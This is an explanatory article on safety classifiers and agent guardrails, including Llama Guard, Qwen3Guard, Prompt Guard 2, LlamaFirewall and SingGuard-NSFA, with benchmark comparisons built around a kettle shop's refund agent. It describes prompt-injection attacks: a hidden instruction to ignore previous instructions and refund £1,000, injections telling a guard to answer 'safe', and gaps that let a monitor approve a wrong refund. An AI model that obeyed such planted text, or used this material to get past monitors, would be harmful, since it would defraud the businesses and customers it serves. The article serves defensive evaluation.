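Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails can both pass text to Llama Guard and act on its output. Meta released the model in December 2023, and builders can download it and run it on their own machines. It is an ordinary language model that Meta trained further to write whether a message falls under any hazard on a list.

### How a language model gives a verdict

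Before a language model writes anything, it computes a raw score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, used this for classification by training the model on prompts with a fixed layout, where the right answer always begins with "safe" or "unsafe". Each prompt has four parts:

1. the task, which is to check either the user's messages or the agent's;
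2. a numbered list of hazard categories, usually with a description of what each one covers;
3. the conversation;
4. the answer format, with "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the text is unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second.

In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the agent suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct answer is "safe" when the task is to check the user, because the question is harmless, and "unsafe", with the code for criminal planning, when the task is to check the agent. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a check on the user's message must leave out the agent's reply, while a check on the reply must include both messages, because the question provides context.

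Suppose a customer emails the kettle firm to say that she has waited three weeks for her refund, and that it would be a shame if somebody put a brick through the shop window. The firm's code copies her email into the prompt, below the list of 14 categories for Llama Guard 4, the latest version. Threats and vandalism both fall in category S2, non-violent crimes. If the model outputs "unsafe" and "S2", the code can send the email to a person.

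The written verdict hides how close the decision was. Suppose the raw scores for the first token are 2.1 for "safe" and 1.0 for "unsafe". The formula from the first section then gives:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{1.0}}{e^{2.1} + e^{1.0}} \approx 0.25$$

The model writes "safe", but a firm with a threshold of 0.2 would still have somebody read the email. This works only if the software that runs the model returns token probabilities as well as text. A score of 0.25 doesn't mean that one in four such emails is a real threat, so the firm should choose its threshold by trying several on its own mail. Because the score covers all the categories at once, Inan and colleagues got a score for each category by running the model once per category with only that category in the prompt. This would take 14 runs for Llama Guard 4.

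### Four versions in under two years

The first Llama Guard had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Llama Guard 2 was built on the newer Llama 3 and had 8 billion parameters, according to OpenRouter's *LlamaGuard 2 8B*. By version 3, Meta was basing its list of categories on a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. That list adds hazards such as defamation, privacy, intellectual property, and false information about elections.

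| Version | Base model | Parameters | Categories | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 6 | Text |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 13 | Text |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 14 | Text |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Llama 3.2 | 11 billion | 13 | Text with an image |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Scout | 12 billion | 14 | Text, alone or with images |

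The fourteenth category, abuse of code interpreters, is Meta's own addition. Meta used only English data for the final training of the first version. *Llama Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, lists eight languages for version 3: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Llama Guard 4 covers the same eight for plain text, but Meta says text sent with an image should be in English.

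The kettle firm might want to check customers' photos. Llama Guard 4 can process a photo together with the email it came with, but it only looks for hazards such as violence or erotica, so it does not detect whether a crack in a kettle is real. Meta also says the model does not support images made with generative AI, which a customer faking a broken kettle might send.

### Meta's own scores

Inan and colleagues measured the first version of Llama Guard by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall over all possible thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1. On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts and OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher, 0.856 to 0.847. Each company did best on the test that matched its own rules. The most informative comparison used ToxicChat, a set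 of real conversations that neither had trained on. Both scored lowest there, Llama Guard at 0.626 and OpenAI's service at 0.588.

Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, the model card for the current version, reports results on another in-house test, this time for checks on replies:

| Replies tested | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% |
| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% |
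| With one image | 41% | 9% |
| With several images | 61% | 9% |

By Meta's own figures, the model misses almost a third of harmful replies in English and more than half in the other languages. A false positive rate of 11% would hold back about 110 of every 1,000 harmless replies. The kettle firm would probably see far fewer false positives, since most messages about kettles are clearly harmless, but a forum for crime writers might see more.

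The card also gives F1, a common score that combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1, like precision, depends on how common attacks are. The hypothetical guard model from the first section, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, has an F1 of 86% on the test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless emails. Its F1 falls to 38% on the shop's real mail, where attacks are rare.

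Meta reports an F1 of 61% for Llama Guard 4 on English text, 8 points better than version 3. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), which presents a competing model, found the opposite. Across seven public sets of English prompts, Llama Guard 3 averaged 79.4% and Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.9%. The Qwen Team had reason to want its own model to win, but none to favor one version of Llama Guard over the other. Version 4 may therefore not be more accurate for a builder who already has version 3 working.

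### Graded labels and checks during writing

The Qwen Team's Qwen3Guard adds a third label to "safe" and "unsafe": "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on an application's rules. To find examples, the team trained a strict model and a lenient one by varying the share of safe texts in the training data, then applied the label wherever the two disagreed. Builders can choose to treat controversial messages as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

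The choice between strict and loose mode changes Qwen3Guard's scores considerably. On Aegis, a test with strict rules, the largest Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive test set, it has 68.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode. The model's labels are the same in both modes, so the whole difference comes from how well each mode fits the test labelers' rules. Any guard model's score depends partly on this fit, and a builder's own rules may differ from those of both tests.

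The Qwen Team's headline average of 90.0% for English prompts is inflated because it uses the better of the strict and loose modes on each test. A builder has to pick a mode without knowing which will do better. Averaging the results for a single mode gives 86.2% for strict and 86.3% for loose, slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard, an earlier model in the same table.

A second version, Stream Qwen3Guard, checks a reply while the main model is still writing it. Many chat applications show text as it is generated, so a check on the finished reply comes after the user has read it. The streaming version adds two small classifiers, called heads, to the last layer of the network, one for the user's message and one for each new token of the reply. It flags a reply only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial, which avoids some false alarms. In 813 replies where people had marked the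 first harmful sentence, the first flagged token fell in that sentence nearly 86% of the time. The streaming version scores around two points of F1 lower than the version that checks finished replies. The kettle firm sends whole emails, so it can wait for the full reply and use the more accurate version.

### Policies written by the builder

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard learn a particular list of hazards in training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that instead take the builder's written policy with each request and reason about how it applies. The kettle firm's policy might forbid replies that promise a refund more than 30 days after delivery, or that insult a competitor, neither of which a general taxonomy covers. If the firm extends its refund period to 60 days, it edits one sentence of the policy and the next check uses the new rule.

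The model also writes out its reasoning, which can help a builder find a badly worded rule. The reasoning doesn't prove why the model reached its verdict, though, and OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) lists hallucinated reasoning among the problems it examines. According to TechInformed's summary of the report, the models beat OpenAI's much larger gpt-5-thinking at applying several policies at once in OpenAI's own test. The summary also lists two limitations: classifiers trained on many labeled examples can still do better on some complex risks, and the models may need too much computing time to check every message.

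Mistral, a French AI company, reduced that computing time with Shieldstral, a model with 3 billion parameters. The builder asks a question in plain language, such as whether a text promotes violence, and the model outputs a single token, yes or no. The probability of that token gives a score, as with Llama Guard. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, the researchers used another language model to rewrite safe texts as unsafe ones, and paired each example with a similar category that did not apply, to teach Shieldstral to distinguish closely related rules. In Mistral's own tests on unfamiliar rules, Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3%, against 94.1% for the smaller of the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which is about seven times Shieldstral's size. For a short rule, the reduced computing time seems well worth the slightly lower score. For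 a policy with several exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard is probably better because it is a reasoning model.

### Checks on facts and tool calls

Besides detecting harmful content, IBM's Granite Guardian can check both answers based on retrieved documents and the tool calls an agent makes (k33g, 2026, *How to use a "guardrail" model with Mini Me*).

For retrieved documents, separate checks test whether the documents are relevant to the question, whether the answer is faithful to them, and whether it addresses what the user asked. If the kettle firm's policy allows refunds for 30 days and the agent promises 60, a content classifier would not flag the reply as hazardous. A faithfulness check should catch the error if the application supplies the policy document along with the reply. It would not catch an agent that accurately repeats last year's policy from an outdated document, because the reply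 would match the document.

Granite Guardian checks tool calls for errors of form or meaning and for details the agent made up, such as an order number. This check requires the list of available tools as well as the conversation, so the builder has more to connect than with Llama Guard. k33g, a developer who uses a small version of Granite Guardian to check conversations, warns that it isn't a perfect detector.

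NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard stays closer to Llama Guard's design. According to NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, it starts from Meta's multilingual Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, and its prompt likewise contains an instruction and a taxonomy. NVIDIA adapted the model using synthetic data from a process called CultureGuard. It did this with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A company can use this approach to make a guard model with its own hazard list without training a language model from scratch.

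### Why a fraudulent refund request passes

Llama Guard 4's category S2 covers replies that enable, encourage or endorse financial crimes, including fraud and scams. If someone asked the kettle firm's agent how to fake a crack in a kettle, the classifier would very likely flag a helpful answer.

But a customer who wants to cheat the firm has no reason to ask for advice. He writes that his kettle arrived cracked and asks for his £40 back. An honest customer might send exactly the same words. The model computes the same score for the same text, so no threshold can separate the two emails, and a better model wouldn't help. The two cases differ in the state of the kettle, the order record, and perhaps the three refunds the dishonest customer has already had this year, none of which is in the email.

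A hazard taxonomy describes harmful content, but an agent often causes harm by taking an ordinary action for the wrong person or in the wrong amount. The only category about tools, S14, concerns attacks on code interpreters, such as attempts to gain extra permissions, so it does not cover a tool call that refunds £1,000.

The builder could add a category for refund fraud and put the order record in the prompt, but a line of code more reliably compares the refund with the price paid.

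Some newer guards start from a list of dangerous operations instead. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a guard whose categories include stealing sensitive information, misusing tools, wasting resources, and generating hazardous actions. This guard could plausibly flag a request to export every customer's address, which doesn't clearly fit categories such as violence or hate. Checking whether a customer is owed £40 would still require the order record.

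Guard models of this kind are also vulnerable to prompt injection. They read the attacker's text as part of their prompt, so the text can include an instruction to answer "safe". Meta warns that such injections may bypass Llama Guard 4 and refers builders to Prompt Guard to detect them. The programmer Simon Willison complained (Willison, in *Announcing Purple Llama*) that the guide accompanying Meta's 2023 launch mentioned prompt injection only once and described it wrongly.

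A content classifier can still be useful to a shop. Category S6 includes replies that call a dangerous object safe, so it should cover an agent that tells a customer to keep using a cracked electric kettle. That mistake could hurt somebody, and it would be hard to catch with a list of banned words.

### Adapting the list

The easiest way to adapt Llama Guard is to edit its prompt. Inan and colleagues prepared the model for this by randomly removing categories from the training prompts. When they removed the category that a text violated, they changed the correct answer to "safe". The model therefore learned to judge text by the categories listed in its prompt, so the kettle firm can delete the elections category and add its own rules.

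This method improved results modestly. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with OpenAI's categories plus descriptions and two to four examples per category. The last score was higher than that of OpenAI's own service. However, OpenAI's categories cover hate, violence, sex and self-harm, much like Meta's, so the test provides little evidence of how well the model would follow a rule unlike anything in its training, such as one about promising refunds after 30 days. A model designed to take new policies is a more natural choice for such a rule.

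Examples also lengthen the prompt, which makes each check slower and more expensive. With 14 categories and four examples for each, the model would have to process 56 examples before the customer's email.

The alternative is fine-tuning, or training the model further on labeled examples. Inan and colleagues found that Llama Guard needed only 20% of the ToxicChat training data to match a plain Llama 2 model trained on all of it, so earlier training on one taxonomy helps with the next. They had trained Llama Guard on about 10,500 prompts and their replies, using eight high-end graphics processors, but a builder who uses LoRA needs much less hardware. Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* page lists LoRA as supported for its hosted version.

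Labeled examples are harder to get than hardware. At 20 attacks a month, the kettle firm would need more than four years to collect 1,000 real ones. It could invent some or have a language model write them, as NVIDIA and Mistral did, but somebody would still have to check the labels and set aside real emails for testing. Small test sets are a problem even for Meta. The first Llama Guard's data contained only 89 prompts about self-harm, and only a quarter of those, about 22, would have been left for testing.

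SingGuard-NSFA uses a third method, which leaves the guard model unchanged and trains a small head on the numbers the model computes for a text. According to Help Net Security, adding such heads to Llama Guard 3 raised its F1 by 17.6 points on the developers' own multilingual test of user requests. Training a head takes much less computation than retraining a whole model, although each new category still needs labeled examples.

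Whichever method builders use, they need to test the threshold again afterwards. Eisele (2026) does this in *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* for a Java application that runs scored checks before and after the main model. The tests run the real classifier.

### Hardware, delay and license

Meta says Llama Guard 4 runs on a single graphics processor. Its published weights take up 24 gigabytes of memory, at two bytes per parameter, and processing a message takes more, so not every processor has enough. Compressed versions need less memory but may be less accurate. The table uses the same calculation for the other models.

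| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 24 GB | Llama 4 Community License |
| Qwen3Guard, smallest | 0.6 billion | 1.2 GB | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, largest | 8 billion | 16 GB | Apache 2.0 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 8 billion | 16 GB | NVIDIA Open Model License |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 20 billion | Fits a 16 GB card, so compressed | Apache 2.0 |

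A small firm can also rent a guard model by the token. DeepInfra lists *Llama-Guard-4-12B* at $0.18 per million tokens, and Cloudflare charges $0.48 per million input tokens for Llama Guard 3. If the kettle firm checks 1,000 emails and 1,000 replies a month, at about 1,000 tokens each including the category list, it pays between 36 cents and a dollar for 2 million tokens, so price is no obstacle at this scale. The firm must send its customers' emails to another company, though, which it may need to mention in its privacy notice.

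A guard model's delay depends mostly on how much text it generates. Llama Guard needs one token for "safe" and a few more for a category code, while gpt-oss-safeguard generates its reasoning first. SingGuard-NSFA's fast mode generates no text and takes 45 to 57 milliseconds, according to Help Net Security.

Meta's license for Llama Guard 4 is free for any company that had 700 million monthly users or fewer when Llama 4 came out, but it sets more conditions than Apache 2.0. A company whose product contains the model must display "Built with Llama" on a related website or page. A company that uses the model's outputs to train and release another model must start that model's name with "Llama". Builders must also give Meta their full legal name, date of birth and organization to download the weights.

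Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* states that Meta's license for Llama 3.2 models that read images does not extend to companies based in the European Union. The main text of the Llama 4 license has no such exclusion, but it makes a separate use policy binding. Llama Guard 4 reads images, so firms in the European Union should also read that policy.

### Whether Meta still maintains it

Meta still offers Llama Guard 4 for download, and the model card showed about 155,000 downloads in a month. Meta's documentation calls version 4 the latest, and the company does not appear to have released a successor since 2025. Meta has since moved from Llama to a new family of models called Muse. The card for one of them, NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*, tells builders to add appropriate guardrails, but its advice on limitations doesn't name any.

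Other software does not fully support version 4 either. Meta's sample code installs a preview release of Transformers, the library that runs the model, and Mozilla.ai's guardrail package leaves out version 4 because that version needs extra software to handle images. The package supports version 3, which is simpler to run.

None of this stops a downloaded model from working. Hazards such as threats and hate change slowly, so a classifier that is no longer updated can still detect them usefully for years. It is less suited to elections, defamation and intellectual property, where Meta says a full judgment may require up-to-date facts. The kettle firm can delete those three categories, but a news site that relies on them would need another system.

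## Prompt Guard and LlamaFirewall: detecting attacks on agents

Llama Guard looks for harmful content, so Meta built separate tools to detect attacks on agents. Meta released them in spring 2025 as LlamaFirewall, an open-source Python library that it also runs in its own products. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe its three scanners in *LlamaFirewall*. Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier that looks for jailbreak wording in text. AlignmentCheck uses a large language model to compare the agent's actions with the user's request. CodeShield applies fixed rules to code that the agent writes.

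Suppose someone emails the kettle firm to complain that a £40 kettle arrived cracked. The sender has also hidden an instruction below the signature, in white text on a white background, to ignore all previous instructions and refund £1,000 to a different card. A person would see only the complaint, but the agent processes all the text, including the hidden instruction.

### Prompt Guard 2

Prompt Guard 2 would very likely flag this email. Meta's model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, defines a text as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attack is harmful or likely to work.

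The definition is deliberately narrow. The first Prompt Guard also targeted injected instructions without such wording, but it raised too many false alarms, because a classifier that receives only the text has no information about what the user wants or what the application is for. If the hidden message only asked for a £1,000 refund to a different card, Prompt Guard 2 should label it benign.

The model comes in two sizes, both built on DeBERTa, a family of small language models from Microsoft.

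| | Prompt Guard 1 | Prompt Guard 2 86M | Prompt Guard 2 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, by Meta's count | 86 million | 86 million | 22 million |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate, English | 21.2% | 97.5% | 88.7% |
| Time to check 512 tokens | 92.4 ms | 92.4 ms | 19.3 ms |

Meta measured the times on an A100, a data-center graphics processor, but both versions are small enough to run on an ordinary processor. The 22M version is weaker in languages other than English because its base model was trained only on English text.

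Meta trained both models on harmless web text, ordinary prompts, known attacks, attacks it generated itself, and attacks its testers had tried on earlier versions. The training also penalized overconfident scores on harmless prompts. Meta credits this change for most of the jump in recall from 21.2% to 97.5%, because a model that rarely gives harmless text a high score can use a lower threshold.

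To measure recall, Meta set the threshold so that the model flagged 1% of the harmless texts in a private test set, then counted the attacks it caught. At those rates, the model would raise 19 or 20 correct alarms and about 10 false ones on the kettle firm's 1,000 monthly emails, a precision of around two thirds. That would be a very good result for a free model, but nobody outside Meta can check the test set.

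Both versions process at most 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 words. Meta advises splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. This takes little extra time on suitable hardware, but every segment is another chance of a false alarm. If each has a 1% chance, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in a ten-segment document is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$$

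or almost 10%. Segments of the same document tend to resemble each other, so the real figure is probably lower. A builder who scans long documents should still set a stricter threshold than one who scans short emails.

According to Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*, the builder only has to install one Python package, download the model, and assign scanners to message types. The guide's first example assigns Prompt Guard only to user messages, so a builder who copies it will leave tool results unscanned, including the order record with its free-text delivery note.

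### AlignmentCheck

AlignmentCheck can detect attacks that contain no suspicious wording, because it checks their effect on the agent. Each time the agent chooses an action, a second language model receives the user's original request, the agent's earlier steps, and the new action. The second model's prompt includes several worked examples, such as one in which an agent that should translate a sentence searches for French courses instead. The model writes a short explanation and a verdict on whether the agent is pursuing a goal that the user didn't set.

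Chennabasappa and colleagues give an example of such a check. A user had asked an agent to look at two people's websites and send them feedback. The agent opened the first site, then an address the user hadn't mentioned, and the auditor flagged that step. The agent hadn't written out any reasoning, so the auditor had only the addresses as evidence. The auditor has more evidence when an agent writes out its reasoning, for example that it is transferring money because a website told it to. But builders who rent a model don't always receive its full reasoning.

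The auditor doesn't read tool results directly, because an instruction planted there could mislead it as well as the agent. At the kettle firm, this precaution also keeps the auditor from reading the order record, so it won't see that the kettle cost £40 unless the agent mentions it.

Whether AlignmentCheck would stop the £1,000 refund depends first on what the firm's code supplies as the user's request. If the code supplies the email, the hidden instruction becomes part of the goal, and a £1,000 refund matches that goal. The firm should instead supply its own goal, such as "handle this email according to our refund policy", and pass the email to the agent as a tool result.

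Even then, the auditor may allow the refund. Its prompt tells it to give the agent the benefit of the doubt and not to treat an action as misaligned if it is related to the goal but not directly aligned with it. Issuing refunds is this agent's job, so a refund of the wrong amount is at least related to the goal. If the hidden text had told the agent to send the customer list to an outside address, AlignmentCheck would be much more likely to flag the action. Meta's documentation page *AlignmentCheck* lists attacks tailored to one application among the risks the tool covers. A builder could make the auditor more likely to catch refunds of the wrong amount by adding examples of them to the prompt.

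Chennabasappa and colleagues call the scanner experimental. They tested it on 600 scenarios in simulated smartphone apps, half of which contained an injected instruction. With Llama 4 Maverick, a large Meta model, as the auditor, it caught over 83% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the harmless cases. Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters raised too many false alarms to be practical, so builders can't save money by using models that small.

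### CodeShield

CodeShield scans code, so it applies to the refund case only if the agent writes some. If the firm lets its agent write database queries, CodeShield could catch one that inserts a customer's text directly into a command, which would let an attacker add their own commands. It would probably pass a query that exports every customer's address, because the query's only problem is its purpose.

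CodeShield is a deterministic check that scans code for more than 50 types of known weakness. Its rules are search patterns, some of which account for the code's structure. A first scan takes about 60 milliseconds and settles roughly 90% of cases at Meta. The rest go to a more thorough scan that takes about 300 milliseconds.

CodeShield had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79% in a test on 50 hand-labeled samples of model-written code per language. It therefore missed about one insecure sample in five, but its warnings were usually correct. When CodeShield rejects code, the agent can revise and resubmit it, much like a retry in Guardrails AI.

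### Meta's results on AgentDojo

Chennabasappa and colleagues compared Prompt Guard and AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, a public benchmark from 2024 with 97 user tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office settings. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains that each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task. The benchmark checks the agent's tool calls and the final state of the simulation, such as whether money has left an account, to determine whether the attack succeeded.

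Meta tested the scanners on published recordings of ten models doing the tasks, rather than running agents itself. The recordings covered runs without attacks and runs with a standard attack that presents the injected instruction as an important message. If a scanner flagged a successful attack, Meta counted the attack as prevented. If it flagged a harmless run in which the agent had completed its task, Meta counted the task as failed.

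| Guard | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Together, the scanners flagged nine in ten of the attacks that had succeeded. But a flag at any point in a recording counted as prevention, even if the agent had already sent the money. The recordings also contain only one style of attack, and Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that Prompt Guard alone may not be enough against more varied attacks.

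The model card reports that Prompt Guard 2 86M prevented 81.2% of attacks, compared with 57% in the table above. The difference appears to come mainly from the threshold. The card's threshold reduced the agent's completed tasks by 3%, and the table's reduced them by 1.5%. Meta could find the threshold for a 3% reduction because it already had the benchmark's results, whereas a builder has to choose one before the emails arrive. At the same 3% reduction, a rival classifier from the security company ProtectAI prevented 22.2% of attacks.

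Meta warns that attackers may design attacks specifically to bypass Prompt Guard. Scores on a fixed set of known attacks don't show how well any of these guards would resist attacks designed to bypass it.

### What the lost tasks and the auditor cost

With both scanners, task completion fell by 5 percentage points, from 47.7% to 42.7%, so the agent failed about one in ten of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. This loss affects all harmless work, even though the scanners help only when somebody attacks. The table below applies Meta's rates to the kettle firm's 20 attacks and 980 harmless emails a month.

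| Guard | Successful attacks per month | Extra harmless emails left unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 1.5 | 7 |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.6 | 45 |
| Both | 0.4 | 49 |

Prompt Guard alone is easily worth using, because it prevents two attacks a month and leaves only seven emails unfinished. Adding AlignmentCheck prevents roughly one more attack but leaves another 42 emails for a person to answer, which takes three and a half hours at five minutes each. The firm might accept this if a successful attack could cost it £1,000. If the refund function already caps refunds at what the customer paid, AlignmentCheck is hard to justify.

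The auditor is cheap to run at this scale. In Meta's guide, builders access it through Together AI, a company that rents out models. llmreference's *Using Llama 4 Maverick 17B Instruct FP8 on Together AI*, a page in a model directory, lists a price of $0.27 per million input tokens and $0.85 per million output tokens. If the agent takes three actions per email, and the check on each action uses 3,000 input tokens and 150 output tokens, checking a thousand emails a month would cost about $2.80. Running a model of this size in-house would require a server with several high-end graphics processors.

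Delay is a bigger problem. The two checks in the website example took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds, so checking three actions would add 2.7 to 4.5 seconds. This doesn't matter for email, but an agent that takes 200 steps to research a memo would spend three to five minutes waiting for checks. Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend full checks for agents that handle sensitive data or critical actions, and are looking at running them only when the risk is high.

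*MAS-Guard* already does something similar. It uses a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 to check whether the user's intent supports an action, but skips this check for actions that only read data. At the kettle firm, such a rule would mean checking the refund but not the order lookup.

### Tests with a running agent

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested what live agents do after a scanner removes part of their information, which a replayed recording can't show. They used 60 longer tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. They argue that AgentDojo is too easy a test of defenses because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through, and its documents rarely contain instructions the agent should follow. A real checkout page might tell the agent to log in first, and a guard that removes every instruction would stop the purchase.

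With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, Prompt Guard 2 reduced the attack success rate only from 37.8% to 27.2%. Without attacks, the agent completed 36 of the 60 tasks with the guard and 32 without it, a difference that is probably due to chance. Under attack, however, the share of user tasks completed fell from 55.5% without the guard to 20.8% with it.

The fall happened because the set-up discarded the whole tool result whenever Prompt Guard flagged it. Often the agent would have ignored the injected instruction, so discarding the result made the user's task fail without preventing an attack. At the kettle firm, one planted sentence in a delivery note would make the set-up discard the entire order record, and the agent couldn't then refund an honest customer. Scanning each field separately and dropping only the delivery note should avoid most of this loss.

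Other classifiers did much worse. With ProtectAI's detector, GPT-4o completed none of the tasks even without attacks. With PIGuard, which Li and two of the same colleagues had helped create, it completed 10%. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a different kind of defense, reports a similar problem on AgentDojo itself. An injection detector cut attack success against GPT-4.1 from 47.0% to 9.5%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed without attacks from 82.7% to 40.1%. Given these results, Prompt Guard 2's narrow definition of an attack looks sensible, even though it lets more attacks through.

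A much smaller test found no benefit. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) used LlamaFirewall's Prompt Guard scanner on tool results in three AgentDojo banking tasks, running each twice with an attack and twice without. Unauthorized transfers went through in four of the six attacked runs, with or without the scanner, and the agent's actions were the same in both cases. The repeats add little evidence beyond the three tasks because they used a setting that makes the model's output as consistent as possible. Still, the result shows that a correctly installed scanner can miss AgentDojo attacks completely.

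The choice of agent model can matter more than the choice of guard. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran a standard attack on three of AgentDojo's settings without any guard:

| Agent model | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% |

*aiAuthZ* (2026) likewise found that two 2026 models resisted the attack in all 20 banking cases, although so few cases can't rule out occasional failures. Li and colleagues think newer models have probably seen this attack in training. If so, the low rates are weaker evidence of how models handle unfamiliar attacks.

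Meta's ten recorded models date from 2024 or earlier, so its baseline of 17.6% is probably too high for recent models facing these known attacks. At Claude Haiku's rate, the kettle firm's 20 monthly attacks would succeed less than once a year even without a guard. Using both scanners together would still leave dozens of harmless emails unfinished every month if they raised false alarms as often as in Meta's test.

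### SingGuard-NSFA

In July 2026, the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group released SingGuard-NSFA, whose guard models cover more kinds of attack than Prompt Guard. According to the SingGuard Team's paper, the models come in four sizes, with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, all based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. Five heads check requests and two check replies. The heads cover misuse of tools and the other hazards mentioned earlier, as well as injections and jailbreaks, malicious code, and leaked secrets such as passwords.

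In classification mode, all the relevant heads score a text in a single pass, which takes 45 to 57 milliseconds on an A100. In the other mode, the model writes an analysis before its verdict, which takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds. The team suggests using the fast mode on all traffic and the slow mode on flagged cases that a person will review. For the email with the hidden instruction, the heads might return high scores for both injection and tool misuse, which would give the reviewer more information about the problem than a single label would.

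The team tested the models on requests, on replies, and on a third set adapted from five public benchmarks, including AgentDojo. These are its F1 scores in classification mode, with Prompt Guard 2 86M for comparison:

| Model | Requests | Replies | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-NSFA 0.8B | 94.1% | 97.8% | 88.2% |
| SingGuard-NSFA 2B | 94.7% | 98.1% | 89.5% |
| SingGuard-NSFA 4B | 95.9% | 98.2% | 90.4% |
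| SingGuard-NSFA 9B | 96.4% | 98.2% | 91.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 20.9% | Not applicable | 39.4% |

The smallest model is about two points behind the largest on requests, so a small firm gains little by running the 9B version. The team acknowledges that the scores in the first two columns may be inflated, because it wrote the hazard list, the training data and both of those tests. Language models generated both the training and test examples, although the team used different prompts for each and removed near-duplicates.

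The third column is the most informative, and it hides a high rate of false alarms. The set has 2,315 attacks and 1,120 harmless texts. The 9B model's recall there is 98.88%, so it caught about 2,289 attacks. Its precision is 84.68%, so it flagged about 2,703 texts in all, of which 414 were harmless:

$$\text{false positive rate} \approx \frac{414}{1120} \approx 37\%$$

The same calculation gives about 3% for Prompt Guard 2. The harmless texts in this set come from collections of attacks, often without their original context, so they probably look far more suspicious than a typical complaint about a kettle. The firm would therefore likely see a much lower rate. It can also set a separate threshold for each head.

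Prompt Guard 2 caught only 12% of the dangerous requests in the first set and 25% in the third. The test is a little unfair, since both sets include requests that don't try to override any instructions, such as plain requests for malicious software. The results are still a useful warning to a builder who plans to install only Prompt Guard.

SingGuard-NSFA checks one text at a time, so it can't detect an attack that builds up over several messages. It also has no head for tool calls yet, although the team says the design could support one.

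Guards that do check tool calls also struggle with injections. *ToolSafe* (2026), which presents one such guard, TS-Guard, found that most guard models recognize a dangerous tool call when the user has asked for something malicious, but do much worse when an injection causes the call. Many also flagged harmless calls because an injection appeared earlier in the conversation. At the kettle firm, such a guard might block a correct £40 refund because of a planted sentence in the delivery note, even though the agent had already ignored that sentence.

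## Fixed rules on tool calls compared with classifiers: the symbolic guardrails study

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on agents has neglected symbolic guardrails, which are deterministic checks on an agent's tool calls or data, in favor of safer models and guard models. For example, code that compares a refund with the price paid doesn't use the delivery note, so a sentence planted there can't interfere with the check. The researchers reviewed 80 benchmarks, worked out which of the stated requirements code could enforce, and ran agents with and without these guardrails.

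### What 80 benchmarks require of agents

Code can enforce a requirement only if somebody has stated it. Hong and colleagues searched for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 presenting a security or safety benchmark for agents with tools. They read 301 candidates, kept 80, and sorted those by what each benchmark tells the agent about safe behavior.

| Instructions to the agent | Benchmarks | Share |
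|---|---|---|
| None about security or safety | 49 | 61% |
| General goals only | 19 | 24% |
| Checkable rules for all tasks | 5 | 6% |
| Checkable rules for single tasks | 2 | 3% |
| Unclear | 5 | 6% |

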